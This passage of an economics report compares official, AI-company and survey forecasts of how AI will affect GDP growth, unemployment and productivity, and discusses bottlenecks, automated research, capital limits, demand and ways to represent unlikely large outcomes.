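| Tasks on which Claude fails | 1.2 pp | 1.0 pp |
| Failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 pp | 0.6 pp |

To allow for failures, Anthropic (2026) multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude. Bottlenecks are tasks that AI does not speed up but workers still have to do, such as classroom teaching. If workers could instead shift their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate would rise to 2.2–2.6 pp before allowing for failures.

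The second estimate of 1.8 pp does not independently confirm the first. Anthropic left out tasks with fewer than 200 observations, a cut-off its researchers chose because it reproduced their earlier result. Counting all the rare tasks in the larger sample would have raised the estimate to about 5 pp a year.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, still cited 1.8 percentage points at Harvard on 24 September 2026, according to Zhao (2026), *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* ("Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the 'AI future'"). The lower figures would have been a fairer summary of what 2025 models could do. But newer models fail less often, so the adjustment for failures would probably be smaller today.

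### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 do let AI improve. They have no probabilities attached.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Extra growth | | +0.4 pp | +3.4 pp | +13.4 pp |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
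| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to official estimates. It adds 0.4 percentage points, which is at the top of the ECB staff's range and twice the OBR's figure. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when US GDP grew by 4.7%.

The growth rate in the extreme scenario is in the middle of Amodei's range, but the economy reaches it only in the final year. The growth comes from AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and more than doubling productivity on the tasks it affects. Faster research contributes almost nothing, since AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030. NPR (2026) reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario, and fewer than half of them find new jobs.

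Korinek and colleagues assume much smaller time savings than the study of Claude conversations, whose 80% cut in time would make a worker five times as fast. In their scenarios, AI makes workers only 35% to 57% more productive on the tasks it affects in 2026, in line with field trials and evidence from firms that lead in using AI.

### What AI executives expect

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that growth of 10% to 20% a year could be sustained once AI meaningfully speeds up science, medicine, manufacturing and other industries, according to saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. He does not commit to a starting date, writing in the essay that powerful AI could be only one or two years away but might also take considerably longer. In an interview, he called 10% to 20% more realistic than 300%, according to a summary by Summify.

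He has been more specific about jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in May that he thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years. That is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job may change without disappearing. The end of the five-year range also moved from May 2030 to January 2031.

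The US labour force is about 167 million people. If unemployment rose from its recent 4.1% to Amodei's range of 10% to 20%, another 10 to 27 million people would be out of work. AI adds about 14 million unemployed people in Anthropic's extreme scenario, near the bottom of the 10 to 27 million range, and only about 1.3 million in its substantial scenario. Anthropic's researchers have so far found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they report suggestive evidence that hiring of young people has slowed.

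Very fast growth combined with very high unemployment would require a very large rise in productivity. Suppose output grows by 10% a year for five years while unemployment goes from 4% to 20%. Output rises by 61% and employment falls by 17%, so each remaining worker has to produce 93% more. Productivity would have to grow by about 14% a year, compared with the 2.1% a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for the United States since the end of 2019.

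Statements from other AI companies are harder to convert. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while AI creates unprecedented wealth. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Neither statement contains a growth rate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ten years at 30% would leave output about 11.5 times the baseline.

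AI companies have a commercial interest in large forecasts, because investors who expect AI to transform the economy will pay more for their shares and finance more data centres. Even a warning about job losses advertises how capable the product is. Official forecasters have reasons to be cautious, because predicting a boom too early may help a government justify spending it cannot afford, and the OBR has had to explain years of overoptimistic productivity forecasts. These interests are a reason to check the assumptions behind a forecast, but they don't make it wrong. Anthropic itself published the revision that cut its estimate by a third or more.

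### What economists and other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveyed both AI company staff and people outside the two camps. Karger and colleagues collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth twice, first allowing for everything they expected and then assuming rapid progress in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030.

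The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, with the median low and high forecasts (10th and 90th percentiles) in brackets.

| Group (answers on GDP) | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts (47) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters (35) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
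| General public (261) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The forecasts for 2045–2049 better show what people think very capable AI would do, because AI doesn't reach the rapid scenario's abilities until after most of the earlier period. Even then, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. The AI experts are more optimistic, and as a group they see roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more if progress is rapid. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability.

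Without that assumption, economists' forecasts are close to official ones. Their forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, and lower than the White House budget office's 2.8%. The economists also expect TFP to grow by 1.2% a year in that period, compared with CBO's 0.8%. The difference may not all be due to AI, since they may also disagree with CBO about immigration or trade.

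On jobs, the survey asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects it to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI, which is similar to the low end of Amodei's range but over 25 years instead of five. The two measures also count different people, because someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another remains in the labour force.

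The survey's one serious weakness is that only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. Answering took an average of eight hours. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it cannot correct for people with an unusual interest in AI being more willing to spend a day on the questions.

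The wording of a survey can matter as much as who answers it. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into their economic model. For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030. In the other survey, where people forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4% for 2025–2029. The periods and samples differ, but the public may expect a lot from AI without expecting GDP to grow much faster.

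The research organisation Epoch AI has built a model that can produce much faster growth. In the model, investment in computing power lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Korinek and colleagues cite it as a benchmark only for the most extreme of their three scenarios. In a separate 2024 paper, Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of "explosive growth" by 2100 at about 50%, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

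### The forecasts side by side

The table combines these forecasts with the official figures from the sections on budget offices, the IMF and central banks. The last column assumes that the extra growth lasts ten years, except in Anthropic's scenarios.

| Forecast | Type | Extra growth a year | Output compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Official baseline | 0.1 pp | +1% |
| OBR and Bank of Canada | Official baselines | 0.2 pp | +2% |
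| ECB staff, broad adoption | Official research | 0.3 to 0.4 pp | +3% to 4% |
| OECD, *Economic Outlook* of 4 December 2026 | Possible gain outside the baseline | 0.2 to 0.6 pp | +2% to 6% |
| IMF, January 2026 | Upside scenario | 0.1 to 0.8 pp | +1% to 8% |
| Anthropic, failures and bottlenecks | Company research | 0.6 to 0.8 pp | +6% to 8% |
| Anthropic, failures only | Company research | 1.0 to 1.2 pp | +10% to 12% |
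| Anthropic, time savings only | Company research | 1.8 pp | +19% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest / substantial / extreme | Company scenarios | 0.4 / 3.4 / 13.4 pp in the year to 2030 | +1.6% / 8.3% / 32.4% by 2030 |
| Economists, all things considered | Survey median, 2025–2029 | 0.7 pp, from all causes | +7% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | Survey median, 2045–2049 | 1.7 pp, from all causes | +18% |
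| AI experts, rapid AI progress | Survey median, 2045–2049 | 3.5 pp, from all causes | +40% |
| Amodei | Executive's conditional forecast | 8.2 to 18.2 pp | 2.2 to 5.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner | Former OpenAI researcher's forecast | 28.2 pp or more | 11.5 times or more |

Anthropic's most cautious estimate overlaps with the upper parts of the IMF and OECD ranges. It is still at least three times what any official forecaster in the table includes in its baseline, though CBO's 0.1 pp may be in addition to technological progress already in its trend.

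The widest gap at Anthropic is between its chief executive's forecast and its research on existing models. The low end of Amodei's range implies more than four times as much extra growth as the company's highest headline estimate. Both forecasts can be reasonable, because the research holds AI at its 2025 level while Amodei describes far more capable systems. But the economists in the survey also considered far more capable systems, and their median forecast was 3.5% growth, about a third of his lowest figure. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone expected the same progress in AI.

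## Why official and AI-company forecasts diverge

Official forecasters and AI executives make different assumptions about how capable AI will become, how much the work it cannot do will hold back the rest, whether it will automate research, how fast firms can adopt it and build the equipment it needs, and whether consumers will be able to buy what it produces.

### How far AI's abilities will advance

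Most official estimates start from gains that researchers have already measured and hold them constant. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, models AI as a permanent rise in productivity that differs by industry, based on studies of how much it already helps workers. The paper was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Bank of Canada staff also leave out future improvements in AI, as did Anthropic's researchers in their estimate from Claude conversations. AI executives such as Amodei instead extrapolate future improvements.

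Extrapolating from past progress has predicted what AI can do better than assuming it would stay at its 2023 level. Acemoglu's 27% labour saving comes from experiments in writing and customer service with models from 2023 or earlier. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

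The cautious forecasters have been more accurate about output so far. Programmers' coding activity has risen several times as much as their software releases, and AI explains little of the pickup in US productivity growth before 2025. Forecasters therefore have good reason to raise their assumptions about what AI can do, but much less reason to expect output to rise in proportion.

### Tasks that AI does not speed up

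Hulten's theorem, the rule behind the task-based estimates, treats each task's share of total cost as fixed, which roughly holds for small changes. If AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by a fifth, bookkeeping's share hardly changes. But if bookkeeping becomes almost free and firms need little more of it, its share falls towards zero, and further improvements save almost nothing.

Suppose a diagnosis requires one scan reading and one physical examination, and each costs $50. If AI makes the reading free but doesn't improve the examination, a diagnosis costs $50 instead of $100, so the same budget buys twice as many. Output can at most double, however well AI reads scans, and only if the people who used to read scans can examine patients instead.

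The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people shift towards a task when it becomes cheaper. At zero, they use tasks in fixed proportions, as in the diagnosis example. At one, each task keeps its share of total cost however cheap it becomes, so the theorem's weights stay correct. The table shows total output when AI improves half of the economy by cost and workers move freely to the other half.

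| Productivity on AI's half | Elasticity of 1 (fixed cost shares) | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0 (fixed proportions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Free | No limit | 4 times | 2 times |

The columns barely differ when productivity doubles, so the simple formula is good enough for the gains in most official estimates, but it fails for the larger gains that AI executives have in mind.

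Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of US GDP:

output relative to today = (1 ÷ (1 − share automated))^(e ÷ (1 − e))

Here e is the elasticity of substitution. At their preferred value of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples. Economists have not settled which value is right. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

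The 18% is also low because the formula holds the amount of other work constant, as if the people and machines that AI replaced stayed idle. If they moved to the remaining two thirds of the economy and were equally productive there, that part would grow by half and GDP by nearly 80%. Whether displaced workers find other jobs therefore affects this estimate more than the AI's infinite productivity does.

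Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide between the two groups largely to weak links, the tasks that limit output because they haven't been automated. Optimists reply that AI may automate these tasks too. For example, if AI made reading scans free, the examination would make up the whole cost of a diagnosis, so automating it would earn far more than before. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data when tasks are complements. Using capital there produces more data, and automation keeps spreading.

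Historical evidence partly supports this reply. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Automation has therefore been removing weak links for decades, but only fast enough to produce ordinary growth. The estimate is fragile because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

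Automating most tasks is also very different from automating all of them, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues, drawing on the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. If people must always do 5% of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises to 3.6 times its original level under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

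Many of the tasks likely to limit AI's effect on growth are physical. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does not directly affect the occupations that employ 38% of US workers, such as construction and food preparation, because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics. Faster progress in robotics would therefore be a stronger reason to raise a long-run forecast than another improvement in office software.

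### When AI does the research

Growth of 10% to 20% a year can last only if productivity keeps rising quickly after firms have adopted AI, and many AI researchers expect automated research to make that happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, traces the belief that AI will surpass all earlier technological revolutions to the idea that it will automate its own development. Lermen (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicting a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

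Economists analyse this possibility with an equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of knowledge = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (stock of knowledge)^β

The exponent λ describes the return to more research. It is 1 if twice the effort produces twice as many discoveries, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use a value of about 3, from research by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each time the stock of knowledge doubles, the same research effort increases it only an eighth as fast in percentage terms.

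Human research effort grows slowly, because training people takes decades. AI research effort can grow with knowledge itself, since better algorithms let the same chips do more research and higher output pays for more chips. Let k be the percentage by which research effort rises when knowledge rises by 1%. Growth then accelerates if:

k × λ > β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, k must be greater than 3. If research effort only keeps pace with knowledge, k is 1, and the growth rate falls to a quarter of its previous level each time knowledge doubles.

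Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI think AI could make this feedback strong enough. If AI can do people's work, an economy can add workers and researchers by building more chips, which is faster than waiting for its population to grow. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that automated research could in principle lead to infinite growth, but they expect the sectors that are hardest to improve to limit it. Some steps in research are also hard to speed up. An AI model can propose a thousand drugs in a day, for example, but testing one may still require following patients for two years.

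In the first of two simulations that combine the feedback with weak links, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in US business since 1950. This makes k about 2.85, just short of the 3 needed, so growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task.

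In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which raises k to about 6.2. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so the real economy is already well behind it.

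Other models differ even more. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let advances in one field speed up research in others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, by contrast, faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. The extra research effort reached by then would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and most of that increase would take decades.

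Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the difference comes from the models rather than from rival schools of thought. In the Anthropic model, AI increases research budgets by raising GDP, but the resulting discoveries do not automate further tasks. Korinek and his colleagues therefore describe the model's research effect as a likely lower bound. The six-year result depends on the assumption that AI labs will fully automate software research.

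*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this research, finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. Lasting growth of 10% or more may therefore depend more on whether machines can build other machines than on whether AI can improve its own software.

### How fast firms can adopt AI and build for it

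Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the work people do, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work. The table shows how quickly that share would have to grow to match each of their scenarios.

| Scenario | Share of work involving AI at the start of 2030 | Increase from mid-2026 | Time for the share to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 3 times | 28 months |
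| Substantial | 12% | 9 times | 14 months |
| Extreme | 30% | 21 times | 10 months |

In surveys, the share of British businesses using AI and the share of euro area workers using it have each doubled in about two years. If AI's share of work grew at the same rate, it would reach almost 5% by 2030, slightly more than in the modest scenario. That estimate is probably too low, because existing users are also giving AI more of their work. But the extreme scenario would require a much sharper acceleration. A company can buy access to an AI model in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank may also need a regulator's approval and a decision about who is liable for mistakes.

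Capital is a tighter limit. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the stock of machines, buildings and other capital is 56% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the increase equals nearly two years of GDP. Building that much between 2026 and 2029 would take extra investment of about half of GDP each year, while all US private investment is now less than a fifth of GDP.

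The substantial scenario would need extra investment of about 12% of GDP a year, and the modest one about 2%. The five biggest data-centre investors may spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, about 3% of US GDP, and some of that spending would have happened without AI. BIS (2026) put the same kind of spending by the five largest technology companies at just over $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together. Investment on the scale of the current boom could therefore support the modest scenario, but not the other two.

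Korinek and colleagues normally assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. They defend this generous assumption by pointing out that much of the capital would be computing equipment, which investors finance worldwide and companies can build in a year or two. If the supply increased by only 1%, the GDP gain in their extreme scenario would fall from 32% to 21%. With unlimited capital, the gain would be 43%.

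This test treats the limit as a matter of price, but some delays are hard to shorten however much companies spend. New data centres need chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to plan and build. The BIS warned in June 2026 that the surge in AI investment "could prove unsustainable" if supply bottlenecks restrained it, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable*. These limits are a strong argument against 15% growth by 2030, but a much weaker one against the same growth in 2040, because builders will have had time to add capacity.

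### Whether enough people can buy the output

The limits discussed so far concern what an economy can produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper published in October, adds a limit on demand. As large-scale automation raises investment's share of output, consumer spending's share falls, which could leave AI developers without enough customers to pay for further innovation.

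The model divides households into workers, who spend most of what they earn, and owners of capital, who save more. Automation moves income from workers to owners, which lowers consumption. Investment in data centres and machines can make up the difference for a while, but investors eventually need someone to buy what those machines make. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, which uses the model for four long-run scenarios, explains that firms expecting a shrinking market may find it unprofitable to automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology works.

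Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which consumers buy $70 billion. A new AI service would cost $2 billion to develop and earn 3% of consumer spending, or $2.1 billion, so a company develops it. After a wave of automation, output rises to $120 billion but consumers buy only $60 billion. The next service would also cost $2 billion, but 3% of consumer spending is now only $1.8 billion, so no company develops it.

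This example works only if consumer spending falls, or at least grows more slowly than the cost of innovation. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, but GDP is so much larger that total labour income is still slightly higher than it would have been without AI. Capital income is 81% higher. If workers spend 90% of their income and owners 40%, consumption falls from 70% of GDP to 63%, but the amount people spend rises by 19%. Consumer spending would fall only if workers lost income outright and owners did not spend enough to make up for it.

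Governments could also prevent the shortage of demand by taxing some of the capital income and giving it to people who would spend it. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI. Imas finds in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that output would shrink only under unrealistic conditions, but that weak demand could push AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Weak demand is therefore a reason for caution about the 2040s and later, but it explains almost none of the gap between today's five- and ten-year forecasts.

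### Which assumptions matter most

Anthropic's scenarios allow a comparison of these assumptions within a single model. The inputs listed by the MIT Stone Center imply a TFP gain by 2030 of 0.72% in the modest scenario and 14.4% in the extreme one, 20 times as much. The table shows how much the gain grows when one assumption changes from cautious to ambitious.

| Assumption | Cautious | Ambitious | Effect on the gain by 2030 |
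|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | 20% of tasks, 35% more productive | 50% of tasks, 123% more productive | 6.7 times |
| Adoption | 20% of the work AI can affect | 60% | 3 times |
| Supply of capital | Scarce | Unlimited | 2 times |
| Bottlenecks | Tasks in fixed proportions | Fixed cost shares | 1.4 times |
| Automated research | No effect | Extra ideas in the extreme scenario | 1.03 times |
| Consumer demand | Not in the model | Not in the model | Probably close to none |

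The capital effect is on GDP, and the other effects are on TFP. The estimates in the last four rows are conditional on the extreme scenario's abilities and adoption.

Assumptions about AI's abilities matter most for forecasts to 2030, followed by assumptions about adoption. Bottlenecks matter little over that period because AI is involved in less than a third of work even in the extreme scenario. Automated research ranks low in importance partly because Korinek and colleagues leave out most of the feedback that Davidson and colleagues include.

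The factors rank differently for lasting growth of 10% or more. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist's growth forecast for 2045–2049 was 7.5 points below the low end of Amodei's range, and assuming much more capable AI closed only 1 point of that gap. Most of the rest depends on whether machines can do the remaining tasks that limit output, including physical work. Automated research is the next most important factor, because it could help machines take over those tasks sooner and keep productivity growing afterwards. Adoption and construction limits mainly affect when fast growth would begin, and demand would matter only if workers' incomes fell.

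## Giving weight to an unlikely but very large change

A forecaster who thinks growth of 10% a year is very unlikely but possible has to choose between publishing the most likely outcome and publishing the probability-weighted average of all outcomes. The two are nearly the same under ordinary uncertainty, but they can differ widely for AI.

### The most likely figure and the average

Suppose a forecaster sees a 95% chance that AI adds 0.2 pp a year to growth and a 5% chance that it adds 10 pp. The most likely figure is 0.2 pp. The average is:

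0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69 pp

Nobody with these beliefs expects AI to add 0.7 pp. That figure is more than three times too high if the large change doesn't come, and the true figure is over 14 times as large if it does. The 0.2 pp describes a possible future, but anyone with these beliefs would have reservations about expecting it. The forecaster would publish 0.2 pp whether the chance of the large change were zero or 40%.

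A probability-weighted average is more useful to an insurer, which takes on thousands of similar risks, than to a government, which will go through the arrival of AI once. The average is also fragile, because each extra percentage point of probability raises it by about 0.1 pp, as much as CBO's whole adjustment for AI, and there is no available evidence that would distinguish a 5% chance from a 6% one.

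The gap widens over time, because the large change compounds. The table assumes growth of 1.8% a year without AI.

| Output compared with no AI | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 0.2 pp a year | +2% | +6% |
| AI adds 0.69 pp a year | +7% | +22% |
| AI adds 10 pp a year | 2.6 times | 16.6 times |
| Average of the 0.2 pp and 10 pp outcomes, weighted 95% and 5% | +10% | +84% |

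After 30 years, more than nine tenths of the average gain comes from the outcome with one chance in twenty.

Economists' answers produce a much smaller gap. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% probability and expected growth of 3.5% in 2045–2049 if it happened, compared with 2.5% overall. Treating these medians as averages, the possibility of rapid progress adds less than 0.2 percentage points to expected growth. If rapid progress brought 10% growth instead, it would add about 1.1 points. The effect on the average depends as much on what very capable AI would do to the economy as on how likely it is to arrive. The economists were also unsure about the economic effect. When Karger and colleagues combined their individual ranges, they found a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 8.4% in the rapid case.

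### What each tool hides

Raising the baseline to 0.7 percentage points is the simplest way to include the large change, and the only one that automatically changes a budget. But readers would think the forecaster expects a moderate boom, when the forecaster actually expects either very little change or a very large one.

A fan chart has a band around the central forecast that shows where outcomes will probably fall. A band covering the middle two thirds of outcomes leaves out a sixth at each edge, so an extreme outcome with a 5% chance lies entirely outside it. Widening the band to cover 99% of outcomes would include the 10 pp outcome, but also everything between 0.2 and 10 pp, which the forecaster in the example considers impossible.

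The Bank of England used to publish fan charts, which showed a most likely path for growth and inflation with a range of outcomes around it. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended giving the central forecast less emphasis and publishing alternative scenarios beside it. He also wanted to abolish the fan charts because of their "weak conceptual foundations", according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. The bank has since adopted the scenario approach.

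A scenario can describe the large change in full, including its effects on wages and taxes. But without a probability, readers cannot tell whether the forecaster puts its chance at one in five or one in a thousand.

In a stress test, officials assume the extreme outcome and check whether a policy would still work. They might ask whether the unemployment benefit system could handle five million new claims in a year. A stress test doesn't need a probability either, but it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The British Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in July 2026 to help officials test policies this way, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026).

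A threshold is a measurable event, chosen in advance, after which forecasters must reconsider their assumptions. It guards against a habit Bernanke criticised, in which staff make small adjustments to the previous forecast and so may miss a change in the structure of the economy. A forecaster who raised their estimate of AI's effect by 0.1 pp twice a year would need 49 years to get from 0.2 to 10 pp.

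Choosing the event is difficult. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed symptoms of an economic take-off in rough order. First, money, chips and talent flow into AI, and its abilities advance rapidly. Later, other sciences progress quickly, cognitive work loses value, robots build robots, and finally the economy grows rapidly. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, gave no numerical trigger points. The early symptoms are already present in the data-centre boom and the progress of AI agents, but waiting for rapid growth would leave little time to prepare.

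David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, suggested watching for companies that expect strong demand but cut hiring sharply because they are using AI instead. He saw no obvious sign of this in July, according to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

A threshold can also produce false alarms. In the third quarter of 2026, US productivity grew at an annualised quarterly rate of 3.6% but by 2.1% over the year, so a 3% threshold would have forced a rethink only if forecasters had applied it to the quarterly rate. Using annual data avoids many false alarms but delays the warning. The OBR usually updates its fifty-year projections every two years, in which time an economy growing by 10% a year would expand by 21%.

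### What official bodies have published

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, in which Wynne and Derr plotted US output per person since 1870 and extended it to 2050 under several scenarios. In the one they considered more reasonable, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which leaves output per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. Two extreme scenarios show a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, while in the other they wipe out humanity and output falls to zero.

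Wynne and Derr labelled both lines hypothetical, saw "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight, and assigned neither a probability. A probability-weighted average would not have helped, because even a tiny chance of unlimited income makes the average unlimited.

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in the IMF's magazine, did give rough probabilities. It sets out three scenarios:

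- Business as usual, in which AI automates some cognitive work and displaced workers move to more productive jobs.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, arriving gradually over 20 years.
- AGI within five years, which would mean by the end of 2028.

Korinek gave each of the two AGI scenarios a chance of more than 10%, or more than 20% together. In the model behind them, output growth accelerates sharply once machines can replace scarce labour. Wages rise at first, then collapse as the economy approaches AGI. He called the scenario in which AGI arrives in 20 years his baseline, whereas budget offices' baselines resemble business as usual.

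IMF staff took up the idea in December 2025, when about 30 of them and 15 outside experts spent a day working through two scenarios. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that both scenarios used the timelines of AI company heads, with AI able to do most cognitive and physical tasks by the early 2030s. The scenarios differed only in the speed of adoption. In the slower one, regulation, public resistance and a loss of investor confidence in 2027 hold AI back. In the "runaway" one, robots build more robots and some firms operate with no employees. The participants discussed jobs, taxes and financial stability, but the published account gives no growth rates or probabilities. The two scenarios are much more radical and much less specific than the IMF's ordinary AI scenario, which has a gain of up to 0.8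 pp a year.

In 2026, other central banks and their research bodies also considered transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise growth far above its recent historical range. The Bank of England's *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) is the programme of a two-day conference in June on what such AI might mean for monetary policy. The BIS published Rungcharoenkitkul's model of weak consumer demand in October. *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, from SEACEN, a research centre for South East Asian central banks, includes transformative AI as one of three paths and advises against relying on single forecasts.

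According to EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026), Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that Board staff were modelling three outcomes of "super intelligence": widely shared productivity gains, displacement of workers, and disappointing returns after heavy investment. As the third outcome shows, an extreme scenario for AI need not involve fast growth.

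Official projections are far more moderate. Miles described AI's effect in the OBR's central long-run scenario as "meaningful but definitely not transformational". Productivity grows by 1.4% a year in that scenario and by close to 2% in a more optimistic one, which he conceded might still be too pessimistic. The Australian Treasury's 2026 long-term report assumes that gains from AI will roughly maintain the status quo, according to The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026).

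| Work | Most extreme outcome | Its probability | Growth in that outcome | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
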